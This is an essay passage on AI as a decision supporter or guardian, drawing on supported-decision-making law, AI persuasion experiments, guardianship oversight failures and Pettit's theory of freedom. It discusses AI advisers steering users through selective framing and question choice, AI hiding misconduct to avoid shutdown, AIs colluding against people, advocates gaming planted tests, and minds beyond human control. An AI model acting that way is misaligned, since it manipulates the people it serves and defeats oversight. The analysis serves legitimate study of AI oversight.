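Daniel can sign his lease no matter who reads it to him, and the reader could be an AI. A superior mind in that role would know far more than he does, but it would have a supporter's duties and no authority to decide for him. Reformers developed these duties for people like Daniel, but the duties seem just as suitable for anyone who takes advice from a much more capable mind.

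### A decision about surgery

Marta is a 52-year-old translator. While looking for the cause of her headaches, doctors found an aneurysm, a weak spot that bulges from an artery in her brain. A surgeon can close it off, but 4% of patients like her die or have a serious stroke as a result. If she leaves it alone, it has about a 0.5% chance of bursting each year, and a burst would probably kill or disable her. (These figures are made up, but people do face choices like this.) She asks an AI what she should do.

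As a supporter, the AI has to explain the choice in terms she can use. A risk per operation and a risk per year are hard to compare, so it could describe 100 people like her. If all 100 have the operation, 4 will come to serious harm almost at once. If none do, about 5 will have a bleed within ten years and 14 within thirty, assuming the yearly risk stays the same and nothing else kills them first. The AI should add that the yearly risk may well change, and that a bleed at eighty would at least come after twenty-eight good years. Then it should ask her to explain the choice in her own words, because people often say they understand when they don't.

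The AI also has to find out what Marta cares about. She may discover that she is less afraid of dying than of losing her languages, or that she couldn't enjoy a holiday while knowing about the aneurysm. Craigie (2021), in *Conceptualising ‘Undue Influence’ in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities*, describes two views of how far a supporter should go. On the first, the supporter finds out the person's wishes and makes sure that others act on them. On the second, the supporter also helps her think, which can include challenging her. Craigie points out that we would think badly of a friend who was asked for help with a decision about contraception or a loan and only supplied the facts and noted the answer. Marta probably deserves the fuller kind of help too, although it gives the AI more opportunities to push her.

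She may rule out the operation in her first message because an uncle died in surgery. The AI should still describe it, with the best reasons people in her position have for choosing it. It should also mention regular scans, with an operation only if the aneurysm grows. If she had begun by insisting on surgery, the AI should explain the case for waiting just as fully. But once she has understood an option and turned it down, the AI should raise it again only if something has changed.

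The AI might prepare questions for a surgeon who talks too fast, or help her tell her husband that she wants to speak for herself at the appointment. It should start from her own words. If it wrote the whole letter to the surgeon, the letter might express what the AI thought she should want, and she might send it anyway because she was tired.

The decision then stays with her. If the AI predicts that she will regret waiting, it can tell her so, and if she still wants to wait, it helps her arrange the scans. It doesn't invent a deadline, or book the operation and leave her to cancel it.

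It is less clear whether the AI should offer an opinion before Marta asks for one. Craigie suggests that even an uninvited "If I were you" might limit the discussion. That seems too strict for Daniel's sister, since he is used to ignoring her advice. It makes more sense for an adviser that is nearly always right, because Marta might stop thinking once she heard its view. If she does ask, refusing would be unhelpful and rather insulting. The AI could answer after she tells it which way she is leaning.

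### How helpers steer

An AI could do all of this and still decide the outcome. If it shows Marta only the coming year, the operation looks eight times as dangerous as waiting. Over ten years the two look about equal, and over thirty years waiting looks three and a half times as dangerous as the operation. All three comparisons are correct, and showing her all of them is better than showing her one, but the AI has to present one first, and she will probably remember one more clearly than the others.

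A human supporter can also lead someone to a decision by how he frames the issue, by guessing her preferences wrongly, or just by his style of conversation, possibly without either of them noticing. The person may defer on purpose, as older patients sometimes do when they would rather trust a relative than state a preference about treatment. Outsiders can make this worse. For example, a doctor may assume that the supporter is in charge and listen to him instead of the patient, and a doctor reading Marta's AI-written summary might likewise rely on it instead of listening to Marta.

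Nina Kohn, an American legal scholar, thinks that support of this kind could transform disabled people's lives. But Kohn (2021), in *Legislating Supported Decision-Making*, argues that the statutes American states have passed to promote it give disabled people no substantial new rights. They mostly protect supporters, along with the banks, doctors and others who rely on what supporters tell them. By late 2024, eighteen states and the District of Columbia had such statutes, but only a few held supporters to a fiduciary duty, which is a strict legal duty of loyalty and care. North Dakota protects supporters from negligence claims by the person they support.

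Research on everyday support shows that steering is common. *Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making in the lives of adults* describes work by Antaki and colleagues, who recorded support workers ignoring clients' suggestions, guiding them to a particular answer, or offering a choice while already getting on with one of the options. In another study, parents and staff reported using supported decision-making for contraception, but the disabled adults rarely had the final say. In a third, many older people with intellectual disabilities said they had retired because their carers asked them to, though most of these carers probably thought they were helping.

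Helping someone choose can also influence what they choose. *Care and choice architecture* (Demic, van den Breemer and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with eleven relatives of Norwegian adults with intellectual disabilities. It describes the relatives as choice architects, a term from nudge theory for people who arrange the setting in which others choose. One mother has a daughter who dislikes suggestions but finds it hard to choose without a starting point. So the mother thinks aloud about which option she would pick and why, and the daughter then makes up her mind. Without this help the daughter might not choose at all, but the mother could easily use it to get the answer she herself wanted.

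Other relatives in the study supported choices they wouldn't have made themselves. One man often pays 600 kroner for a haircut he could get for 300. His sister, who manages his money, accepts this because the expensive hairdresser treats him with respect. Demic and colleagues heard only from the relatives, so it is hard to know how often the people they support would describe the help the same way.

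### What the law counts as undue influence

Article 12 requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence. The UN committee's General Comment identifies undue influence by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation between supporter and supported person. Craigie points out that this test is narrow, because a supporter can take over someone's decision without any obvious wrongdoing. A kind AI that arranged Marta's figures for her own good might show none of these signs, unless the arrangement itself counted as manipulation.

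English courts usually ask whether someone has overborne the person's will. In *Re T* (1992), a pregnant woman refused blood products after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The woman had given up that faith, and she raised the subject unprompted. The first judge didn't think the mother's influence was undue, but the Court of Appeal found ample evidence that it was. Lord Donaldson accepted that persuasion is allowed, however strong, if the patient still decides for herself. The question was whether she meant her refusal or was "merely saying it for a quiet life", to satisfy someone else, or because she could no longer think for herself.

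This test would detect a domineering mother but would probably miss a skilled persuader. If the AI shows Marta the thirty-year figure and she chooses surgery, she means what she says and can give reasons, rather than agreeing just to avoid conflict.

Courts can also infer undue influence without direct proof when a person trusts someone who has the upper hand over her and the result calls for an explanation. Almost anyone who relied on a superior mind would meet the first condition. But a result usually calls for an explanation because it is bad for the person, and a benevolent AI would mostly produce results that looked good. Craigie notes that this kind of approach doesn't protect against influence that is invasive but beneficial.

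Craigie's own proposal, adapted from an idea of the philosopher Philip Pettit, is that support becomes undue influence when it limits the person's ability to respond to features the options already had, or limits what she and her supporter can discuss about them. This would cover threats, bribes and emotional leverage, and plausibly also an AI that showed Marta only one time span, since that hides something about the options. Craigie worries that courts might use such a broad test to set aside too many decisions. The remedy would also come too late for Marta, because a court can't undo brain surgery the way it can cancel a contract.

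Some protection therefore has to come before the decision. A conflict-of-interest rule could stop the hospital that would sell Marta the operation, or the insurer that would pay for it, from controlling her AI. The company that built the AI might have a milder conflict if it earned more when she kept using it.

Marta could also name a monitor to watch over her supporter. In British Columbia, people can appoint a representative to help them make decisions, and in one large set of these agreements, close to 90% named a relative. When people chose a monitor, about 30% picked a friend and another 30% picked someone outside their immediate family, perhaps because they wanted a more detached view. A friend who read Marta's conversations with the AI would notice a threat or an obvious lie, but couldn't tell that the AI had chosen each explanation from a thousand options by predicting what Marta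 would do after reading each one.

### What makes an AI persuasive

The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that the most effective way to change people's minds looks a lot like good support. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults in three experiments. Participants talked for nine minutes on average about one of 707 political issues with a model instructed to argue for a particular position. The researchers compared their agreement, rated on a 100-point scale, with that of people who had no persuasive conversation.

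The average effect was 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message that the same model had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models different instructions, including to tell stories or to appeal to the listener's moral values. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence persuaded people most, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. On average, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A friend checking Marta's conversations for manipulation would probably look for flattery or pressure, and might be reassured to find an AI that patiently answered every worry with facts.

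The facts were often wrong. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, and 78% of the time otherwise. But telling another model to invent information didn't make it significantly more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. If so, a superior mind that never made a factual mistake could be just as persuasive, and checking its facts would not reveal that it was steering people.

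Persuasiveness rose by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used in training. The method of training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that probably differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also built a system that predicted which of at least twelve possible replies would be most persuasive. It raised the persuasiveness of a small model that could run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9. They estimated that an AI combining all the best features would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

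If Marta starts at 45 on a scale where anything above 50 means she has the operation, the average conversation could take her to about 54, and the most persuasive kind to about 61. People may be harder to persuade about brain surgery than about housing policy, and the participants were paid volunteers who may have been more patient than most. But these models are much weaker than current ones, let alone a superior mind.

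Giving the models personal information added only about 0.4 points, which suggests that tailoring arguments to individuals matters less than many people feared. But the models had at most a participant's opinion, an explanation of it and nine facts such as age and party, far less than the years of messages that the schoolteacher's adviser had from her.

If a clumsy supporter tries to steer Marta, it will often fail, or she will notice. A better persuader has more effect without necessarily leaving more signs of it, so a monitor has less evidence when the stakes are higher. Asking Marta whether she was happy with the help wouldn't reveal much about whether the steering was good, since a skilled enough persuader would win her approval either way.

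### When people ask for a guardian

Some users want an AI to take charge. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave someone less in control of her life:

| Category | What happens | How it might look in Marta's case |
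|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI encourages false beliefs | It agrees that her surgeon must be hiding something |
| Value judgement distortion | The user lets the AI judge what is right or good | It tells her that a good mother would have the operation |
| Action distortion | The user lets the AI make or carry out decisions that depend on her values | It chooses for her and writes a letter that she sends unchanged |

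Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Severe cases in the other two categories were rarer. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health and wellness, and under 1% of those about software.

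These rates measure the risk of harm, since a single conversation seldom shows what someone believed or did afterwards. But Sharma and colleagues did find people who immediately regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted. Some of them wrote "It wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their intuition.

Some users treated Claude as an authority over them. They called it "Master", asked its permission for routine decisions, or told it "you know better than me". Others consulted it about almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first. Most people who treated it as an authority saw it as an expert or mentor, which may be reasonable. The figures are rough because some of the "Master" conversations were role-play, and the classifier also picked up users who had made Claude call them master.

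Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms more positively than usual. Ratings were lower when users had evidently acted against their own values, but still above average when they had come to believe something false. A developer who trained a model only to please its users might therefore teach it to act as their guardian. The researchers tested one model used in training to predict what people prefer, and it neither encouraged nor discouraged this behavior much.

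Sharma and colleagues count deference as harmful only when it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions that don't reflect the person's values. This seems right for single decisions. If Marta tells the AI to pick whichever hospital has the best record, she has decided how to choose. If she lets it decide everything, it has in effect become her guardian, and she may lose the skills she would need to make her own decisions again. A supporter could still pick the hospital as she asks, but it should keep bringing the larger choices back to her.

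### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on this. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally favour her autonomy over her welfare. Claude should also avoid encouraging people to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Anthropic suggests that Claude may be manipulating someone if it would be uncomfortable telling her how it is influencing her, or would expect her to be upset if she found out.

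The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. They count selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints as possible forms of steering. A model may point out concerns, and may gently push back for the sake of the user's long-term well-being, but it should ultimately respect the user's autonomy.

For Marta, the two sets of rules would lead to much the same conduct. They differ more in how a well-meaning adviser might get around them. OpenAI's rule names the technique that the schoolteacher's adviser used, but the adviser could claim that it was serving her interests and had no agenda of its own. Anthropic's warning sign would probably catch this adviser, because the adviser could predict that she would be upset to learn how it had arranged the page. It might miss an adviser whose users had come to like being steered. A test of what someone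 would endorse on reflection also relies on the AI's own prediction.

Neither document shows how models behave in practice. The Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied took place the month before Anthropic released its constitution, so they aren't a test of it.

### Asking questions instead

Koralus proposes building AI that works like a good philosophy tutor instead of AI that nudges people. The tutor makes sure a student has faced the main questions about a subject, then leaves the student to answer them. The aim is a judgement that would survive any relevant question. Koralus compares this to choosing dinner from a well-stocked fridge. Someone who has shopped with care can eat what is there and would probably stand by the choice after thinking about it. That is less likely if the fridge contains only cake and champagne.

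Marta might drop her objection to surgery if the AI asked whether her uncle's operation was anything like hers. On Koralus's view, the new judgement would still be her own even though the AI raised the question, because she reached it by answering the question for herself.

But the AI can also steer her by choosing which questions to ask. It could ask how she would feel if the aneurysm burst while she was looking after her grandchildren, or how she would feel if she woke from the operation unable to speak. Both are fair questions. If there are twenty fair questions and she has the patience for five, the AI can choose from 15,504 sets, before counting different orders. If it can predict her answers, it may well find one set that leads her to surgery and another that leads her to scans.

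Koralus accepts that questions can manipulate and that a tutor's own opinion influences which ones the student is asked. Koralus responds that the AI must itself be seeking the truth, but this makes the user's freedom depend on the AI's motives. Koralus also makes a more practical proposal, that users should own and control their AI and draw on lists of questions that communities of truth-seekers develop and revise. If surgeons and former patients had agreed on a list before the AI met Marta, the AI would have much less room to choose its own questions. But the list might not include a question about losing her languages, so she would need to be able to add her own.

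If Marta would keep her judgement after hearing all twenty questions in any order, it hardly matters which five she hears. The problem is worst when she could reach either of two judgements and defend both, and people are especially likely to want help with decisions like that.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, make a broader proposal in *Positive Alignment*. They want AI to actively help people flourish as well as avoid harm, much as psychologists began to study well-being after decades of concentrating on illness. They warn that this could become paternalism if a system had hidden values and pushed everyone towards a narrow idea of a good life. They therefore distinguish guidance that users have consented to from goals that someone else sets for them. Users could also choose an AI that simply follows instructions.

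Marta might ask her AI to make sure she doesn't keep putting off her scans. Even if it then reminded her more often than she liked, this would still be support, because the aim is hers and she can withdraw it. It is harder to call the AI's help support when the request is as vague as "help me flourish", since the AI would have to decide most of what that means. Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to decide what flourishing means for them. But the AI would presumably help them work that out, and its choice of questions would again affect the answer.

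Researchers could measure how much the AI's choice of questions matters without knowing its motives. A hospital could randomly assign patients to either a published list of questions or questions the AI picks for each person. If 40 in 100 patients chose surgery with the list and 60 in 100 did with the AI's questions, the AI would be changing the decisions of at least 20 in 100, even if every conversation looked fair. It might be helping those patients see what they really wanted, or steering them. To find out, the researchers would have to test how well each group understood the risks and ask patients about their values before the AI spoke to them.

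## How human guardians are held to account

A hospital that compared an AI's questions with a published list would be checking the AI without relying on its good intentions. Courts supervise human guardians in a similar way. They can read a ward's bank statements and send someone to see him, though they can't measure how much his guardian cares about him.

### What the law requires of guardians

Suppose a court makes the retired builder's daughter his guardian once he can no longer follow a bank statement. The rules vary between countries and American states, but she would probably be subject to most of the following controls.

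Before appointing the builder's daughter, the court can check her criminal record and debts. It may also require a bond, which is an insurer's promise to repay the builder, up to a fixed sum, if she steals or mismanages his money. The insurer can then recover what it paid from her. Because the insurer could lose money, it has its own reason to check her finances, and a court may refuse to appoint someone whom no insurer will cover.

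A daughter who is her father's guardian owes him a fiduciary duty. She can't buy his van cheaply or lend his savings to her husband without the court's permission, even if she thinks the terms are fair. This rule makes misconduct easier to prove, because a court only has to find that she mixed her interests with his, not that she meant to cheat him.

She also files an inventory of what he owns and then, usually every year, a set of accounts. If he starts with $200,000, receives a pension of $30,000 and spends $40,000, he should have $190,000 left. If the bank statement shows $150,000, a clerk who knows nothing about dementia can see that $40,000 is missing. But if the $40,000 she reported as spending went to a care home that her husband secretly owns, the accounts will balance and the clerk may notice nothing.

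A visitor or investigator from the court can talk to the builder alone, and the court can appoint a lawyer for him. Some of these lawyers argue for what the client wants, while others tell the judge what they think is best for him. If the builder wants to go home and his lawyer thinks he shouldn't, there may be nobody in the courtroom arguing for what he wants.

If something has gone wrong, the court can reduce the guardian's powers, replace them or order them to repay money. Someone can sue the guardian on the ward's behalf, and prosecutors can charge the guardian with theft or neglect. A ward who recovers, perhaps from a head injury, can ask the court to restore their rights, but will usually need medical evidence.

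### Who watches parents

Parents don't need a licence or file accounts, but other people see how they treat their children. Teachers see most children five days a week, and in many places the law requires them to report suspected abuse. Grandparents and neighbours notice problems too. After a report, a child protection agency can visit the family, offer help or ask a court to remove the child. These checks are aimed at serious harm, so an agency wouldn't investigate a father for pushing his daughter into law school.

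Children also grow up, and can then tell people how their parents treated them, stop visiting and raise their own children differently. Parents who expect to be frail one day have a selfish reason to care what their children think. But the builder won't recover and tell his daughter what he thought of her decisions. A superior mind might have less reason than a parent to care what its wards think, since it would have no old age in which to need their help.

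### How well the controls work

*Guardianships* (2004), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found that every state had laws requiring courts to oversee guardians, but that courts varied in how they did it. GAO's *Guardianships* (2010) illustrated the effects of poor oversight with 20 closed cases in which a guardian had been at fault. Guardians in these cases had improperly taken $5.4 million from 158 people, an average of about $34,000 each.

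In six of the cases, courts had put people with criminal convictions or serious money problems in charge of valuable estates. In twelve, courts failed to supervise the guardian. A former taxi driver in Missouri embezzled more than $640,000 from an 87-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease and spent some of it on a Hummer. County workers found the man living in the guardian's filthy basement. In Kansas, a guardian and his wife sexually abused the residents of a group home and billed Medicare for it as therapy. The Missouri and Kansas guardians both went to prison. Managers at an Alaskan agency stole at least $454,000 from its wards, who got only part of it back. Nobody faced criminal charges in that case.

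GAO also tested how four states certified professional guardians. Its investigators invented two applicants, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number. The applicants obtained certification, or met the requirements for it, in Illinois, Nevada, New York and North Carolina because nobody there checked credit or Social Security numbers, even though guardians may manage other people's money. GAO had chosen states that didn't require fingerprint checks or long training courses, so the results may not hold in stricter states.

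These cases can't show how common abuse is. GAO gathered hundreds of allegations from 45 states and the District of Columbia, but could find no organisation that counted guardianships or complaints about them. Many courts didn't track how many guardianships they were supposed to monitor. By a commonly cited estimate, about 1.3 million American adults have guardians, so the 158 victims could be a small fraction of all victims or, less plausibly, most of them. Gurnon's *If Your Parent Has a Guardian, Be On Guard* quotes a November 2016 GAO report that still described the extent of abuse as unknown. The federal government, by contrast, publishes national figures on child abuse every year.

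There is also little evidence about which controls work. The magazine Financial Advisor reports that GAO recommended criminal background checks in 2016 but warned that they miss a lot, partly because many cases of elder abuse never reach a prosecutor. NAELA, an association of elder law attorneys, summarises an official finding that courts with small budgets may be reluctant to pay for unproven monitoring methods. Experts have listed warning signs from their own experience, but *Red Flags*, a guide to these lists, reported that no scientific study had established which signs reveal abuse.

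### Britney Spears

A ward may also struggle to leave a guardianship that has most of the usual controls. In 2008, after the singer Britney Spears had twice gone into hospital for psychiatric treatment, a Los Angeles court put her under a conservatorship, California's name for adult guardianship. Her father controlled her personal affairs and, together with a lawyer, her money. The court decided she wasn't able to choose her own lawyer and appointed one. Over the next thirteen years she released four albums and performed in Las Vegas for four years.

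The court received accounts and sent investigators. The New York Times later reported that Spears had told an investigator in 2016 that she wanted the conservatorship to end. The investigator thought she should have a path to independence, but recommended keeping the conservatorship for now. In June 2021, Spears told a judge in open court that people had made her work and take lithium against her will, and that she hadn't known she could ask to end the arrangement. The judge let her hire her own lawyer in July, suspended her father in September and ended the conservatorship in November. Her father has denied mistreating her.

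Supporters of the conservatorship could credit it for her successful career, which should have been good evidence that she could run her own life. If she had done badly, they could have used that as a reason to keep it too. She never managed alone during those years, so neither side had a record of how she did without it. Unlike the retired builder, she also had fans who protested outside the courthouse and reporters who looked into her case.

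### What each control relies on

Each of these controls works only under certain conditions, and a superior mind might not meet them:

| Control | What has to be true | With a superior mind |
|---|---|---|
| Screening and bonds | Past conduct predicts later conduct | Earlier, weaker versions may be a poor guide |
| Inventories and accounts | A reviewer can recognise a bad decision | Often true for money, less often for advice |
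| Fiduciary duty, lawsuits and prosecution | The guardian has something to lose | Unclear, and its developer may lose more than it does |
| Visitors and lawyers | The ward can complain and be believed | She may not know that she has anything to complain about |
| Removal | Someone can take away the guardian's powers | Uncertain, especially once people depend on it |
| Restoration of rights | The ward can show that she no longer needs a guardian | Impossible if she has to match the guardian |
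| A child's independence | The ward will one day be able to judge the guardian | Less likely as the competence gap widens |

A reviewer doesn't have to be as capable as the guardian. Someone who can't solve a difficult sudoku can check a finished one, and a clerk can catch a brilliant embezzler. People could probably check some of a superior mind's decisions in the same way, especially those that have measurable results.

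Other decisions might be beyond them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve their interests as the ants understand them. In one version, the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise. When a fungus strikes, they can lead infected ants away from the colony, but they can't make an antifungal, and many colonies die. In another, the humans have more freedom but get their satisfaction from killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. Some ants get eaten, and nobody can explain the problem to the other ants because they have no concept of a farm.

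Conitzer writes about how people could give a superintelligent AI sensible instructions, but the ants would have just as much trouble supervising a guardian. An ant court that approved only what it understood would forbid the antifungal, while one that also approved things on trust couldn't tell the antifungal from the anteater farms. Yearly accounts might make matters worse, since the farms would look successful by greatly increasing the number of anteaters killed.

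The comparison probably overstates the difficulty for everyday advice. An investigator with full records could understand why the schoolteacher's adviser put the contented pilots at the bottom of the page. Conitzer also considers an AI that knows each subject about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study. With a lot of effort and help, people could still contribute usefully to its decisions, but he sees little reason to expect AI to stop at that level.

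It is harder to say whether a superior mind would have anything to lose. The Missouri guardian lost eight years of his life, but it isn't clear what a prison sentence would mean for an AI. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that AI systems have no recognised legal status, and proposes making AI agents "legal actors" that have duties even if they have no rights. A court could then say that an AI had broken the law, but a duty doesn't deter anyone by itself. If the AI did want to keep running, the threat of a shutdown might matter to it. But it could avoid a shutdown by hiding its misconduct as well as by behaving properly, and a superior mind would be unusually good at hiding it.

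An advocate of a parental AI could fairly answer that it has nothing to gain either, since most of the allegations that GAO collected involved money, and an AI has no use for a car bought with a ward's money. That removes much of the need for bonds. But the AI's developer could still profit from steering people, and an honest guardian can be wrong about what her ward wants. Spears's investigator, for example, may have had nothing to gain from recommending that the conservatorship continue.

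Removing a guardian takes a judgement and the power to enforce it. Police can arrest a taxi driver, but the United Nations ended South Africa's mandate over Namibia and could not make it leave. People could switch off a superior mind only if it let them or they had kept a means of doing so that it couldn't get around. A court that dismisses the builder's daughter can also appoint his nephew to replace her, but people who dismissed a superior mind might have to choose between a similar AI and managing without one.

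The ward's complaints are the weakest part of the system. A finding of incapacity already makes human wards less credible. Suppose the schoolteacher found out what her AI adviser had done and complained. Suppose also that the AI is right in 99 of every 100 disputes like this. A judge who always sided with the AI would be right 99% of the time but would reject every valid complaint.

### AIs that check one another

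Other AIs might be able to judge a superior mind's decisions if people can't. Laukkonen and colleagues favour "many legitimate centers of oversight" over a single institution that decides for everyone. Several AIs from different developers could review each decision and report to people when they disagreed.

How much it helps to have several AIs check decisions depends on how independent the AIs are. Suppose each of three AIs misses 10% of bad decisions. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only 0.1% of bad decisions. But if half of each one's misses come from a shared blind spot, perhaps because they learned from much the same data, all three will miss about 5%, fifty times as many. Adding ten more AIs with the same blind spot wouldn't bring the figure below 5%.

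Someone also has to settle disagreements between AIs. If two AIs give a judge opposite accounts of a pension reform too complex for her to follow, she may choose the more persuasive one. Having AIs argue before a judge would work better if an AI had to identify one specific claim she could check, as a good accountant might point to a single forged receipt. It would fail if the AIs colluded against people, which they might do without meaning any harm, for instance if they all concluded that people were better off not knowing how their AI adviser steered them.

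### An AI advocate for the ward

Each person could instead have her own AI to argue her side, as a court-appointed lawyer is meant to. The schoolteacher's AI could read her page, tell her how the adviser had arranged it, and help her complain.

The advocate would have to know what the ward wants, which is hard when the ward can't understand the decision. In another of Conitzer's stories, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they knew what humans know. It can't usefully ask them, so it interprets their behaviour and decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what ants would want in such cases, because an ant that understood the question would no longer be much like an ant. If the Council chose to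 maximise the ants' pleasure instead, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them, and an advocate who did the same for the ward would be acting as a second guardian.

For decisions that the ward understands, the advocate could follow her instructions, and she should be able to choose and dismiss it. Spears's position changed quickly once she had her own lawyer. People could also test advocates the way GAO tested the certifiers, by planting cases whose right answers they already know. They might plant a hundred pages with misleading layouts and see how many the advocate reports. An advocate that recognised the planted cases could do well on those and badly on the rest, so a good result would be reassuring only if the advocate couldn't tell planted cases from real ones.

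### Powers that lapse

Some countries require guardianships to be reviewed even if the ward doesn't ask. German courts, for example, must reconsider an adult guardianship at least every seven years. A stricter rule would end the guardian's powers on a fixed date unless someone renewed them. If that rule applied to a superior mind, people could be free of it without having to prove that it had done anything wrong.

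The danger is that people would renew the AI's powers every time. If 40% of people would vote for renewal without persuasion and the AI could win over another 15%, it would get a majority. Requiring a two-thirds majority would prevent this, unless the AI could win over another 27%.

The powers could instead lapse for one month every year, regardless of what anyone wants. People would practice managing without the AI and learn how well they could do it, which nobody knew in Spears's case. Some people would come to harm during that month, so it would make sense to exempt services like emergency medicine.

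A lapse can be enforced only if the AI needs something that people control, such as authority to make payments from a bank account. It would therefore limit a guardian that manages people's money, but not the schoolteacher's adviser, which had no legal powers and needed only her attention.

### Liability for the developer

The last possibility is to make the developer pay for harm its AI causes. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who do these things must pay for any harm they cause, even if they were careful, under a rule called strict liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a model state law that would apply this rule to catastrophic harms. Victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control.

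Strict liability is attractive here because a court can apply it without understanding the AI's decision, knowing only that the AI caused the harm and who developed it. An article in Lawfare argues that the threat of lawsuits can push developers towards safer practices, as it does in other industries.

But someone has to notice the harm and prove what caused it. If an AI causes $1 million of harm each time it steers someone badly, and one victim in 50 can prove it, the developer expects to pay only $20,000 each time. For the developer to expect to pay for the full harm, courts would have to award $50 million to each victim who won, and if no victim can prove the harm, no award is large enough. Ramakrishnan warns that liability can also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A company that never measured how its AI adviser steered people would have less to hand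 over in court. Fines can also change an AI's behavior only while its developer is still able to modify it.

American politicians have become much more interested in liability since AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI. Making users liable would be odd if the AI were their guardian, because it would be like fining a ward for what his guardian did. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan proposed a law in October 2026 that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

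The three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, while leaving states free to adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They published the text on 2 December 2026, Targeted News Service reported. It is still a discussion draft, and only one sponsor, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

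The schoolteacher would probably gain little from the liability rules in any of these proposals. She is the adviser's user, not a third party, and what happened to her wasn't a catastrophe. If the company designed the adviser to steer people, the steering wasn't unintended either.

Other parts of the SAFE AI Act might help her more. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them. Like a court's visitors, they could look for problems without waiting for a complaint. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. If the center used this power early enough, human reviewers could have more time to learn how to check AI's decisions before its capabilities got too far ahead of them.

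## Whether a benevolent guardian beyond anyone's control leaves people free

Courts watch human guardians because some of them steal from their wards or neglect them. Suppose a superior mind did neither, cared about people, judged correctly what was good for them and interfered only a few times a year. Nobody could overrule it or switch it off, but nobody had ever had a reason to try. If being free means being left alone, people under this guardian would be nearly as free as they are now. An older view implies that they would have lost their freedom as soon as the guardian became too strong to resist, however rarely it interfered.

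### Open doors and a doorkeeper

Roman republicans held that a slave with a kind master was still a slave, because he could do as he liked only if his master let him. The philosopher Philip Pettit has built a modern theory of freedom on this idea. Isaiah Berlin, an earlier philosopher, had thought that a person is free to choose when all the doors in front of her are open. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut one whenever he liked. Someone who lives with such a doorkeeper is dominated, even if the doorkeeper never shuts a door.

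Pettit's best-known definition, from 1997, has three conditions. One party dominates another to the extent that:

1. It is able to interfere with the other.
2. Its interference would be arbitrary.
3. The interference would affect choices that the other could otherwise make.

Power is arbitrary in this sense when its holder can use it at will and nothing forces him to respect what the people affected see as their interests, even if he uses it kindly and predictably. In his later work, Pettit asks whether those people control the interference. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, describes one of Pettit's examples, in which a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and tells her not to return it until a day after he asks for it. She limits his choices without dominating him, because she is following his instructions. She would dominate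 him if she kept the key because she had decided for herself that he ought to drink less.

For Pettit, misleading someone about an option or manipulating how she sees it also counts as interference, even if the option stays open. The schoolteacher's adviser therefore interfered with her choice when it rearranged the page. It would have dominated her even if it had left the page alone, because she would have received honest pages only as long as it preferred honesty.

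The ability to interfere can't be enough by itself for domination, because then anyone strong enough to rob a stranger would dominate many passers-by. *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, a 2019 article by Dorothea Gädeke, warns that this can make the definition far too broad. Pettit now distinguishes a mugger's brief opportunity from power that rests on a lasting inequality, which is the kind a superior mind would have.

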